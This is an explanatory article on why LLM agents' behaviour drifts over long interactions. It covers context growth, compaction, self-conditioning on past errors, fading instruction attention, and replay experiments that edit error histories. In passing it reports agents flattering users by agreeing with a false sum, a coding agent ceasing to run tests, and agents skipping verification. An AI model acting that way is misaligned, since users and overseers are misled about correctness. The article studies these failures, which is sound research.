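# Why the behavior of language model agents drifts over long interactions, and how to detect it

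## What drift means and how an agent's past enters its next decision

A language model agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) chooses one action after another. It may edit code and run it, look up a customer's account and write a reply, or make offers in a negotiation. Anthropic's guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". Over a long run, an agent can start to act differently even though nobody has changed its instructions, and a developer who checks only its first few actions will miss the change. For example, an agent selling an item may hold out for a high price at first but give way more easily an hour later, or a coding agent may stop running the tests. Researchers and developers call this drift, though they do not all mean the same thing by it.

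Researchers also use agents as stand-ins for people in games and negotiations. If agents and people behave alike at first but differ widely ten rounds later, the difference alone doesn't show that the agents drifted, because people also change over a long game.

### The agent loop

A model's next output depends on its weights, which are the numbers fixed during training, and its context, which is all the text it receives when it produces that output. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) point out in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* that past experience can therefore affect future behavior only if someone updates the weights or the experience stays in the context.

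Most deployed agents run with fixed weights. *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) attributes this to the cost of training infrastructure, the risk that new training erases old abilities, and the new safety evaluation each update requires. Some newer systems do update weights during use, but context alone can change an agent's performance substantially. Mirtaheri and colleagues tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-9B, on streams of related tasks. With the weights frozen, keeping records of past attempts in the context raised its average success rate from 28.8% to 49.4%. Adding weight updates raised it to 51.6%.

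*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works. The program first assembles a prompt containing the system prompt (standing instructions that apply to the whole run), descriptions of the available tools, and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and generates new tokens. These may form a tool call, a structured request such as "run this shell command". The program then executes the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and queries the model again. This can happen hundreds of times before the model replies to the user. When the user responds, the program adds the model's reply and the user's new message to the prompt.

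In Codex, each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so earlier material stays word for word until space runs short. The requests are also stateless, meaning the server does not rely on a stored conversation, so the program resends whatever the model sees of its own past. Each item has a role label that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant, and the model's own earlier messages have the assistant role.

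An invented negotiation shows what builds up. An agent is selling a used bicycle, and its system prompt sets a minimum of $200 and asks for the best price it can get. A turn is one message or action by one party, and a round is complete when both parties have acted. (Bolin uses "turn" more broadly, for everything between a user's message and the agent's final reply.)

In round 1 the buyer offers $150. The model receives the system prompt and this offer, and asks for $300, adding that the tires are new. In round 2 the buyer offers $180. The model receives the system prompt, the first offer, its own reply, and the new offer, and asks for $270. In round 3 the buyer offers $200, and the context now holds three offers from the buyer and two demands from the agent. Those two demands look like the start of a series that falls by $30 a round. Training rewards a model for likely continuations of text,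 so $240 is a natural next demand. If a buyer had opened a new conversation with $200, the same model might have asked for $300.

Some experiments present the past in a form other than a growing exchange of messages. *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?* (2026) includes several prompt formats for a repeated gambling game. One reports the outcome of the last choice and the running total. Another lists the choice, reward and penalty for every past round. In a third, the model writes a plan that takes account of its mistakes, and later prompts include this plan along with the last three rounds. Agents with identical weights can thus play the same game with quite different records of the past, and in the third format that record includes the model's own interpretation of what went wrong.

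### When the past no longer fits

Every model has a context window, a limit on the number of tokens it can handle in one call, counting input and output. Anthropic's *Context windows* gives a limit of one million tokens for the company's current models and compares the window to working memory. It also says that accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills, an effect known as context rot.

Long runs reach the limit anyway, and developers then use compaction, which replaces older parts of the context with a summary. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a version in which Claude writes the summary and the developer can keep the most recent turns word for word. The agent then works partly from its own paraphrase of what it did. The bicycle seller's summary might keep the $270 and omit the tires, or record "willing to come down", which nobody said.

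Anthropic cautions that aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. Tablan and colleagues cite measurements by Zahn and Chana in which compaction lost 60% of the facts and silently dropped constraints on the agent's behavior. OpenAI returns the compacted material as an encrypted item that people are not meant to interpret, so a researcher who has logged the entire run still cannot see everything the model is working from afterwards.

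Developers train thinking models to write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning may or may not stay in the context on later turns. Anthropic keeps it by default on recent Claude models, but on older ones, such as Haiku 4.5, the system removes it from previous turns. In round 3, a seller whose reasoning was kept would see its demand for $270 and its reasons for choosing that number, while a seller whose reasoning was removed would see only the demand.

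### What counts as drift

Drift is a change, over the rounds of one run, in how an agent would act in the same decision situation. How an agent would act means its probability of choosing each option, and any single choice is only a sample from those probabilities. Decision situations are the same if they have the same instructions, options and relevant facts. To test whether the bicycle seller has drifted, one could compare its responses to the $200 offer after two rounds of haggling with its responses without that history (a fresh-context control). Suppose it asks on average for $240 with the history and $300 without it. If the history contained no good reason to ask for less, the agent has drifted by $60.

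Drift is different from falling accuracy. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) separates accuracy on each step from accuracy over a whole task. An agent that gets each step right with a constant, independent probability of 0.99 completes 100 steps without a mistake in only about 37% of runs (0.99^100), yet it is as reliable at step 100 as at step 1. Accuracy also falls when later steps are harder. An agent can also drift in traits for which accuracy has no meaning, such as generosity.

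An agent's behavior can also change by chance, because a model samples its output and can answer the same prompt differently each time. An agent that cooperates with probability p in every round, independently of earlier rounds, switches between cooperating and not cooperating from one round to the next with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18% for p = 0.9 and 50% for p = 0.5, even though the agent isn't drifting. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) makes this distinction for agents that play games with each other, where switching can come from a shift in the underlying probability, from uncertainty within each round, or from both. One run in which a generous agent turns stingy is therefore weak evidence of drift. But chance can also start real drift, because a random early choice goes into the context and the agent then conditions on it.

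Sensible adaptation is the hardest thing to distinguish from drift. If the buyer mentions an identical bicycle down the street for $210, a good seller lowers the price, and this isn't drift because the relevant facts have changed. Other cases are less clear. The buyer's rising offers are evidence of what the buyer will pay. The agent's own two price cuts don't show what the bicycle is worth, but a negotiator could reasonably argue that going back up to $300 would wreck the deal. Whoever measures drift has to decide which parts of the history count as reasons, preferably before looking at the results. The experiment by Mirtaheri and colleagues shows why this decision must be explicit. With past attempts in its context, the agent needed fewer lookups, as one would hope, but it also frequently skipped inspecting and verifying the task at hand.

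Other papers define drift by an outside standard. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, measure how far a model's output probabilities are from those of a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn of a conversation. A model can score high without having changed if it is equally far from GPT-4.1 at every turn. Both models also receive the same growing history, so the measure would miss a change that the history causes equally in both. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) counts behavior that diverges from the system prompt. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a classification of incidents, includes behavior that departs from what the user currently wants, which may happen because the user's wishes changed and not the agent's behavior.

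### The gap between agents and people

Human behavior is another outside standard that can move. Let A_t be the average behavior of the agents in round t, and H_t the average behavior of people in the same round of the same task. The human gap is A_t − H_t, and its change since round 1 is

(A_t − A_1) − (H_t − H_1).

The first bracket is the change in the agents' behavior, and the second is the change in the people's. Suppose that players can give away some of their play money, and that people give 10 tokens in round 1 and 4 in round 10, while the agents give 11 in both. The gap grows from 1 to 7, and the formula gives 0 − (−6) = 6, entirely because the people changed. This is realistic, since human contributions to the common pot in public goods games typically decline over the rounds. The table compares this case with three other invented ones.

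| What happens | People, round 1 → 10 | Agents, round 1 → 10 | Gap, round 1 → 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the people change | 10 → 4 | 11 → 11 | 1 → 7 |
| Only the agents change | 10 → 10 | 11 → 17 | 1 → 7 |
| Nobody changes | 4 → 4 | 11 → 11 | 7 → 7 |
| Both change alike | 10 → 4 | 11 → 5 | 1 → 1 |

Researchers cannot distinguish the top three rows if they measure the gap only in round 10. Measuring it in both rounds still doesn't show whether the people or the agents opened it. In the bottom row, the agents now give less than half of what they gave at the start, but a researcher who tracked only the gap would miss this because the gap stays small and steady.

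Sinha and colleagues note that people usually get better at a task with practice, so an agent can fall behind them in accuracy even if its own accuracy doesn't drop.

Even a clear change in the agents' average, A_t − A_1, does not establish drift. By round 10 the agents may face stingier partners or have fewer rounds left to play, and either could justify giving less. The average can also stay the same while half of the agents become more generous and half less generous.

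### Four proposed causes

When an agent drifts while its weights stay fixed, the cause must be something that has entered its context, and researchers have proposed four candidates. The first is the accumulation of text, much of it no longer relevant, which *Agent Drift* (2026) describes as pollution of the context window. The second is self-conditioning, in which the agent's earlier errors, still in the context, make further errors more likely. The third is own-history deference, in which the model gives a statement or plan more weight because the model produced it earlier, or because someone says it did. The fourth is influence from the other party, which may be a user who presses a point, an opponent in a game, or another agent whose behavior the first agent picks up.

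Own-history deference is also called sycophancy toward the model's own history. Ordinary sycophancy is directed at the user. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), a user claims that 18 − 12 = 5, and the model agrees although it would otherwise have answered 6. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) extends the concept to cases without a factual error. Under its definition, the user expresses a belief, a preference or a view of themselves, and the model moves toward it at the expense of independent judgment. The definition excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement.

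Sycophancy, like drift, is easy to confuse with sensible adaptation. Some tests treat any change of answer after a user objects as sycophancy. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) argues that the model's uncertainty matters too, since a model that was unsure of its first answer has more reason to reconsider. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) uses a stricter standard from earlier work, under which a model is sycophantic if it moves further toward the user's belief than rational inference would warrant.

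The same standard applies to a model's own earlier statements. If one contains evidence, such as the result of a calculation, the model should use it. The fact that the model made the statement adds nothing to that evidence. In the order of priority that Bolin gives for Codex, the model's own messages rank last.

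## Models of how small deviations grow, level off or die out

The proposed causes of drift imply different curves. If an agent's errors make further errors more likely, its error rate should climb during a run. If accumulated text only dilutes the instructions, drift should depend only on the amount of text, whatever its content. Researchers have turned several such ideas into equations, the simplest of which includes no drift.

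### Failure without drift

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and can't repair a mistake. It then completes t steps without error with probability p^t. Setting p^t equal to a chosen success rate s and solving for t gives the horizon, the number of steps at which the success rate falls to s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For s = 0.5, the horizon is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues, who derive the formula, use it to argue that small gains in step accuracy matter more than they seem to. Raising p by half a percentage point, from 0.99 to 0.995, doubles the horizon to about 138 steps, and raising it by another quarter of a point doubles it again.

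This agent fails more often on longer tasks even though it never changes, so a success rate that falls with task length is not evidence of drift. A more useful measure is the hazard, the chance that a run that has not yet failed will fail at a given step. In this model, the hazard is the same at every step.

The same formula underlies a well-known argument against language models in general. LeCun (2023), a computer scientist then at Meta and New York University, presented it in *Objective-Driven AI*, a talk at MIT. He argued that if any one token has probability e of taking the output outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. He concluded that such models are "doomed" and that only a major redesign could fix the problem. The slides for a later talk, *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025), repeat the formula and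 conclusion but add the words "assuming independence of errors".

Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, lists three assumptions behind the formula: the error probability is the same at every position, errors are independent, and errors cannot be undone. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the first. It argues that a few key tokens carry most of the risk, while grammar and the preceding text almost determine the rest. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026), a follow-up, puts key tokens at 5–10% of the total. If every token in a 1,000-token answer has a 1% error rate, the whole answer is correct about 0.004% of the time. If only 50 tokens carry that risk and the rest carry none, it is correct about 60% of the time. This delays the decline, but success still falls exponentially with the number of key tokens.

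The third assumption is the weakest for agents, because they can correct errors. A coding agent, for example, can run its code, see a test fail and fix the bug. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect of recovery with a model in which a run is clean, contaminated by an error, or irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails with probability 0.05 and recovers with probability r. With r = 0, about 10% of runs survive 100 steps, and with r = 0.25 about 60% do. In the long run, the share of surviving runs still falls exponentially, but by about 0.5% per step instead of 3%.

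These numbers are illustrative, and real recovery rates are hard to find. Wang and colleagues also had Claude annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed. Some agent or tool flagged a problem in 31%, but no response removed the error. These figures don't show how often agents recover, because the sample excludes every run in which an agent caught its mistake and went on to succeed. Miranda proposes a more direct test, checking whether a model with recovery fits success rates at different lengths better than (1 − e)^n, but reports no results.

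### Errors that lead to more errors

Self-conditioning breaks the assumption of independence. A simple model shows what it could do. The model is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real agent. Let x be the share of errors among the agent's steps so far, and let the chance of an error at the next step be

e0 + b·x

Here e0 is the error rate with a clean record, and b is the strength of the feedback. If the chance of an error at the next step is higher than the share so far, the share tends to rise, and if it is lower, the share tends to fall. The share comes to rest where the two are equal:

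x = e0 + b·x, so x = e0 / (1 − b)

With e0 = 0.01, the error rate levels off at 2% when b = 0.5 and at 10% when b = 0.9. Even strong feedback therefore doesn't have to cause a runaway decline.

As b approaches 1, the resting share rises steeply, reaching 100% at b = 0.99, and the share of errors converges on it extremely slowly. Franchini (2025), in *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth*, reviews the mathematics of processes in which each outcome depends on the share of earlier outcomes. For a rule of this form, the distance to the resting share shrinks in proportion to t^−(1−b). To halve that distance, the total number of steps must grow by a factor of 4 when b = 0.5 and about 1,000 when b = 0.9. With b = 0.9, an agent that starts with a clean record averages about 4% errors after 100 steps and 5% after 1,000, still far from its resting share of 10%. An observer who stopped after 100 steps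 would see errors growing with no sign of a plateau.

Early luck also matters. With b = 0.9, an agent that gets its first step wrong has a 91% chance of getting the second wrong too. Such runs average 69% errors after 100 steps, against about 3% for runs that began correctly. Because few runs begin with an error, the overall average is only 4%, which obscures how badly those few go.

The curve changes completely if the number of past errors matters instead of their share. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) adds a fixed amount c to the error probability for each error expected so far. If the error rate with a clean record is q, the rate at step t is then

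q(1 + c)^(t−1)

With q = 0.01 and c = 0.05, the expected error rate is 11% at step 50 and 98% at step 95. The paper offers this as a qualitative approximation and does not fit q or c to data. The two models differ in how correct steps affect later errors. If the error rate depends on the share of past steps that were wrong, a long run of correct steps reduces the effect of an early mistake, but if it depends on the number of past errors, that mistake raises the error rate as much at step 90 as at step 2. A researcher could test which model fits better by giving a language model histories of different lengths with the same share of errors. Only the model based on the number of errors predicts a higher error rate after longer histories.

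There is some evidence of feedback. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) reports that inserting failed actions into an agent's history lowered its success rate by 1.9 to 3.8 percentage points more than inserting neutral turns of the same length. That comparison does not show which feedback model is right.

A third possibility is that accuracy holds up for a while and then collapses. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) found such collapses in repetitive tasks, typically at lengths of 10 to 300, far too short to fill the context window. It explains them with a model from physics in which errors at all positions influence one another. In a language model, however, a later error can't affect an earlier output.

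### Continuing as the same kind of author

The feedback models don't explain why past errors should matter, but the way language models are trained might. Text by a single author tends to be consistent, so a page full of spelling mistakes is probably followed by more of them. A model that learns to predict text therefore benefits from inferring what kind of author is writing and continuing in the same way. This is one account of in-context learning, the ability of a model to pick up a pattern from its context without any change to its weights. When the text is the model's own, the model imitates itself. Sinha and colleagues similarly suggest that self-conditioning occurs because much of training consists of predicting the likely next token, so an error-prone history makes further errors more likely.

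Suppose that 95% of authors are careful and make errors in 1% of their steps, while 5% are careless and make errors in 20%. Before reading anything, an ideal predictor gives the first step about a 2% chance of being wrong. If that step is wrong, the probability that the author is careless rises from 5% to 51%, and the predicted error rate for the next step rises to 11%. It then takes about 14 correct steps to cancel the effect of that error.

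Even so, an agent's average error rate doesn't rise over a run. Generating text by sampling from these predictions is equivalent to choosing an author at random at the start and writing as that author throughout. Individual runs diverge, with about 5% settling at an error rate of 20% and the rest at 1%, but the average is about 2% at every step.

Franchini describes a purer case, the Pólya urn. It starts with one black and one white ball, and each ball drawn goes back with another of the same color. The share of black balls settles in every run, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1. An ideal predictor that begins with no idea how common two outcomes are behaves exactly this way. Franchini notes that how closely a trained network matches the ideal predictor is a separate question.

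The average gets worse only if errors also come from another source, such as a step that is too hard for the model or a tool that returns wrong data. Each of these errors then counts as evidence of a careless author, so the model adds imitated errors to the ones it could not avoid.

The account also applies to behavior that isn't an error. A history of generous offers would make another generous offer likely, and the bicycle seller's two price cuts would suggest a seller who keeps cutting. But copying could produce some of the same effects. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) found that small models became much more likely to repeat a tool call that had just failed. The probability of choosing that call from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards, despite the error message. The paper attributes this mainly to copying. Copying predicts that an agent will repeat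 the same mistake, while inference about the author also predicts new mistakes of the same kind.

### Fading attention to instructions

Another explanation is that the instructions at the start of the context receive less attention as the context grows. Attention is the mechanism an LLM uses to weight each earlier token when it computes the next one. The weights add up to 1, so new text can reduce the weight on old text. If all tokens had equal weight, a 200-token system prompt would receive 20% of the attention in a context of 1,000 tokens and 0.2% in a context of 100,000.

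Real models don't weight all tokens equally, so how much the instructions fade depends on the model. If training led a model to give each instruction token 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, the same system prompt would still receive about 17% of the attention at 100,000 tokens. Attention weights also measure influence only imperfectly, because a token can receive a lot of weight without changing the output much.

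The idea became prominent with *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024), in which Li, Liu and colleagues had pairs of chatbots with different system prompts talk to each other. Within eight rounds, models such as LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 followed their system prompts noticeably less well, which the researchers attributed partly to declining attention. These models are now several generations old, so the result is weak evidence of how quickly a current agent loses track of its instructions.

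If an agent drifts because its instructions lose influence, it should return toward its default behavior. If it drifts because it infers from the history what kind of author it is, it should move toward the behavior in that history. For example, a model that is polite by default but told to be blunt would become more polite if its instructions lost influence. If it were inferring an author from the history instead, it would stay blunt as long as its earlier replies were blunt.

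In *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, Raju and Netrapalli (2026) also locate the problem in attention, but they argue that small errors in the attention mechanism add up until they cross a threshold and the model outputs a wrong token. This can happen even if the instructions lose no weight. Their two-parameter formula closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of repetitive tasks, with some exceptions.

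The accounts differ in what should happen to an agent's error rate over a run, and in what should happen when a researcher intervenes.

| Account | Average error rate during a run | Effect of correcting past errors in the context | Effect of repeating the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, independent errors | Flat | None | None |
| Feedback from the share of errors | Rises, then levels off | Returns to e0 | None |
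| Feedback from the number of errors | Rises faster and faster | Returns to the clean-record rate | None |
| Inference about the author | Flat, while single runs move apart | Falls | May fall, since instructions are also evidence |
| Fading instructions | Rises as text accumulates | Little or none | Falls |

### Drift that levels off

Dongre and colleagues argue that drift is bounded and that reminders can reduce it. They measure the distance from GPT-4.1 by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the model under test gives the possible next tokens y the probabilities q(y), and GPT-4.1 gives them p(y), the divergence is

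D = Σ q(y) ln[q(y) / p(y)]

D is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and has no upper limit. If one model gives "yes" and "no" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the other gives 0.5 to each, D is about 0.37.

Dongre and colleagues describe the change in D from one turn to the next with a recursion:

D_(t+1) = D_t + g(D_t) + η_t − δ_t

The term g is a systematic change that depends on the current level of D, η is random noise, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers D when D is high and raises it when D is low, D settles around a fixed level. For example, if g halves the distance between D and 10 at every turn, and there is no noise or reminder, a run that starts at 2 goes to 6, then 8, then 9.

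They tested this on two tasks, using LLaMA-3.1-8B, LLaMA-3.1-70B and Qwen2-7B. In the first, a model rewrote a passage over eight turns. It had to use exactly three bullet points, a formal academic tone and 100 to 200 words, while new messages pushed it to be more conversational or add a personal anecdote. In the second, models played customers with fixed goals in τ-bench, a set of simulated retail and airline service conversations.

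Divergence fluctuated but did not keep growing. In the rewriting task, it averaged about 15 for the larger LLaMA model and 17.5 for the smaller one. In the service conversations, it averaged between 5.8 and 6.9 for the three models and changed little from early to late turns.

In the service conversations, the researchers also restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7, and average divergence fell by 6% to 12%. A second model, o1, rated how well the simulated customers kept to their profile and goal on a five-point scale. Its average ratings rose from between 2.7 and 2.9 to between 3.3 and 3.4. In some cases divergence began to rise again after a reminder. The fading influence of instructions could explain these results, but so could the model inferring its behavior from the context, because a reminder is new evidence about how the customer should behave. The comparison runs had no neutral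 message in place of the reminder, so it's also unclear how much of the effect came from restating the goal rather than from interrupting the conversation.

The evidence for a force that pulls divergence back is much weaker. Dongre and colleagues fitted a line to the change in D at each turn as a function of its current level, and took a negative slope as a sign of such a force, but pure noise would also produce one. Suppose D is drawn independently at every turn from a distribution with a mean of 15. After a value of 20 the next change is −5 on average, and after a value of 10 it is +5, which gives a slope of −1. Four of the six fitted slopes are within 0.25 of −1.

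Other results of the fit are hard to reconcile with the theory. For LLaMA-3.1-8B with reminders, the slope is −2.44. Taken literally, this means that D overshoots its resting level at every turn and the swings grow by 44% each time, so it never settles. For LLaMA-3.1-70B, the estimated resting level rose from 14.8 to 15.7 with reminders, although the paper describes a consistent fall. GPT-4.1 is compared with itself, so its resting level should be zero, but the estimate is 1.8.

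The experiments show that divergence from GPT-4.1 need not grow quickly over a short conversation, even under pressure, but not that it stays level for hundreds of turns. In the feedback model with b = 0.9, the average error share rises by only about two percentage points in the first eight steps, and noise as large as that in these experiments could easily hide such a slow rise.

### A simulation of accelerating drift

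*Agent Drift*, by Abhishek Rath, reports the opposite pattern, in which drift speeds up. Rath simulated 847 multi-agent workflows and combined 12 measures into a stability index from 0 to 1. The index fell by 0.08 per 50 interactions during the first 100 interactions, and by 0.19 per 50 between interactions 300 and 400. Detectable drift appeared after a median of 73 interactions. Tasks succeeded 87.3% of the time in stable systems and 50.6% in those that had drifted.

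These figures come from simulated interaction histories, not measurements of deployed agents. Rath modeled the behavior of GPT-4 and Claude 3 models, so the results follow from Rath's assumptions. The simulation's parameters are available only on request, so readers cannot tell which assumption produces the acceleration. The comparison of stable and drifted systems is also partly circular, because the index includes the rate of human intervention and the paper then reports that systems with a low index need about three times as many interventions.

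Rath attributes the acceleration to feedback, with one unnecessarily long answer setting a precedent for the next. This is plausible, but feedback alone doesn't determine the shape of the curve. The share model also has feedback, and with b = 0.5 it levels off at 2%.

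## Experiments that edit the record of an agent's own errors

The feedback models assume that an agent's past errors make new ones more likely. Ordinary runs can't show whether this is true, because a hard task can cause errors both early and late. *The Cost of Failure* gives an example from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. An agent built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, completed 40.1% of the chores when its history contained no failed actions, and 6.7% when failed actions and their error messages made up at least 40% of the text. The earlier failures may have caused more errors, or the hardest chores may have produced the most failures.

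Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by replaying a run. They stop the run, edit the record of past errors in its history, keep everything else the same, and let the model continue. If enough replays turn out differently, the edit caused the difference.

### Planted errors in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues chose a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. In each round the user sends one word, and the model adds that word's number to a running total and replies with the new total. If the total is 57 and the next word is worth −19, the correct reply is 38.

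The researchers counted a round as correct if the model changed its previous total by the right amount. If the total in round 10 is wrong, round 11 still counts as correct if the model adds the right amount to that total.

The experiments used Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all told to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the smallest two got the first round right almost every time. The models also stayed close to perfect over many rounds when they only had to look up words or add pairs of numbers. The errors came from keeping a running total. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 rounds in more than half of its runs. The compounding formula predicts a similar result for an agent with constant accuracy, but accuracy within single rounds also fell as the runs went on, which the formula does not predict.

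By a late round, the context contains more text and more errors. To separate their effects, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them were wrong, and measured accuracy at round 100 (the paper calls rounds "turns"). If the whole history is correct, a drop in accuracy since round 1 suggests that the longer context is the cause. A further drop when a history of the same length contains more errors suggests that the errors also reduce accuracy.

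Accuracy at round 100 was below its initial level even with a correct history, and it fell further as the share of wrong replies rose. This is the most direct evidence for self-conditioning, because the researchers set the error rate themselves. Simple copying doesn't explain the further drop well, since repeating old totals should do as much damage when they are right as when they are wrong. The result fits the idea that the model infers from its history what kind of author it is continuing. It doesn't show whether the share or the number of past errors matters, because the two rise together at any given round.

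The larger models Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, which all have more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at round 100 when their history was correct. Their accuracy still fell as the share of planted errors in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because larger models are better at producing the likely continuation of a text.

### Attempts to remove the effect

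Unlike models without thinking, the Qwen3 models with thinking turned on had about the same accuracy at round 100 whatever the error rate in their earlier replies, even when every one was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for succeeding at a task, may have weakened these models' tendency to continue a text in the same way. The program also removed the model's reasoning from the history after each round, so the model approached each new word afresh. The researchers read the reasoning and found that it did not refer to earlier answers.

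Asking an ordinary model to reason step by step did not have the same effect. Gemma3 models stop reasoning if their history contains answers without reasoning, so the researchers wrote a program to add reasoning to the planted rounds. Accuracy still fell as errors in the history increased. This test is harder to interpret than the main one because written reasoning can go wrong in the lookup or the addition, and the researchers could not control every kind of mistake.

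They also told models to check their previous total and recalculate it if necessary before handling the next word. Gemma3 models that reasoned step by step did better in early rounds, but their longer replies filled the context window sooner, and accuracy then collapsed more sharply. Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check itself.

A sliding window, which showed Gemma3-12B only its most recent rounds, worked better. The smaller the window, the longer the model kept an accurate total. The method suits this task because the next total depends only on the last total and the new word. On a task that required a fact from round 3, an agent would lose that fact once the round left the window. A smaller window removes correct text along with the errors, so the test doesn't show how much of the gain came from hiding mistakes.

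To see whether self-conditioning matters outside the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues counted failed runs in which other researchers' annotations described an agent repeating its mistakes or building on them. These made up about 48% of failures in ALFWorld, 33% in WebShop (a simulated online store), and 20% in GAIA (a set of questions that require tools such as web search). One WebShop agent kept rewording its query and paging through irrelevant results. But an agent that can't do a task will also repeat itself, and nobody edited these histories to test whether earlier errors caused the later ones. The percentages therefore measure how many failures resemble self-conditioning, and the share it caused could be much smaller.

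### One wrong number carried forward

A single planted error can also persist without causing new ones. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) had Qwen3-8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. For each record, the model wrote a line containing the number of records so far, the record's code, the sum of two integers and a copied token. If the code had appeared before, it had to flag a duplicate instead. The model's own lines stayed in its context. With no error planted, it never miscounted in 20 runs (8,000 steps).

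In a follow-up experiment, at about step 100, Serval altered a line the model had already written so that the history showed a count 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number, and its count was still 10 too high when Serval checked 16 to 20 steps later. Serval then repeated the runs with a reminder of the correct count before every later message. All 20 returned to the correct count within two steps.

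This experiment shows that a wrong value can survive because the model relies on its own last line. A bicycle seller whose compacted history gave its last demand as $230 instead of $270 could go wrong in the same way. The experiment does not show self-conditioning in the sense that Sinha and colleagues tested, because a model that goes from 111 to 112 has added one correctly and makes no new error under their scoring. The model was also following the ledger's rules when it carried the previous count forward.

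Text irrelevant to the task can cause the first error. In another condition, Serval placed a block of irrelevant prose and made-up codes before each record. The model miscounted in all 20 runs on each of two computers, but its error rate on codes and sums did not detectably rise. Once the count was wrong, it rarely became correct again, and on one computer 63% of all lines had a wrong count.

Useful text caused similar problems. A list of the codes seen so far cut errors in recognizing duplicates to about a quarter on one computer, but it disrupted the count in every run.

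Serval then tested whether a reminder could keep the count correct while the irrelevant text continued. Over 200 steps, the model miscounted in 15 of 20 runs with the irrelevant text alone, in none when an exact reminder preceded each message, and in 19 when neutral text of the same length replaced the reminder. When the model received a single reminder after its first miscount, 8 of 15 runs returned to the right count for at least five steps, but 4 of those later went wrong again. The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count, and a deployed agent often has no such source.

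The model got worse at recognizing duplicates even without any added text. The hazard of a first mistake rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% afterwards. Some late repeats were of codes from 150 or 300 steps earlier, and the model often missed these. It also flagged new codes as duplicates once in the first half of the runs and 39 times in the second. The hazard still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, so self-conditioning was probably not the only cause. However, that check is based on only five late errors on each computer.

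The main limit of these experiments is that they test one small, compressed model, with no thinking step, on one artificial task in French. Adding one is also far easier than most of the tracking an agent has to do. In the experiments by Sinha and colleagues, for example, the running totals went wrong without any interference.

### Failed actions that changed nothing

*The Cost of Failure* tests how failed actions affect an agent. The researchers stopped ALFWorld runs a quarter or half of the way through and inserted one to three failed commands with their error messages. These commands changed nothing in the simulated house, and the agent kept the same number of remaining actions. For comparison, the researchers inserted the same number of neutral turns with the same number of tokens. The table gives the change in success rate, in percentage points.

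| Point in the run | Turns inserted | Failed commands | Neutral turns | Extra effect of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | 1 | −4.7 | −0.9 | −3.8 |
| A quarter | 2 | −5.7 | −3.8 | −1.9 |
| A quarter | 3 | −8.2 | −5.6 | −2.6 |
| Half | 1 | −4.3 | −2.3 | −2.0 |
| Half | 2 | −6.0 | −3.0 | −3.0 |
| Half | 3 | −8.8 | −5.9 | −2.9 |

The failures did more harm than neutral text in every row, but with three insertions, neutral text alone accounts for about two thirds of the loss. The extra harm doesn't grow steadily with the number of failures, as it should if each past error adds to the chance of another. Three repeats of the quarter-way test gave nearly identical results, but they used the same chores, so they are little help in estimating how much the effect varies from chore to chore.

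The researchers also deleted real failures from the history. Success rose by 2.0 to 2.5 points when they removed the latest failure and by 13.6 to 20.0 points when they removed the latest two. The second result comes from a different set of runs, because many histories did not contain two failures. Deletion also shortens the history, and this time the researchers made no comparison with a history of equal length, so part of the gain may have come from removing text of any kind.

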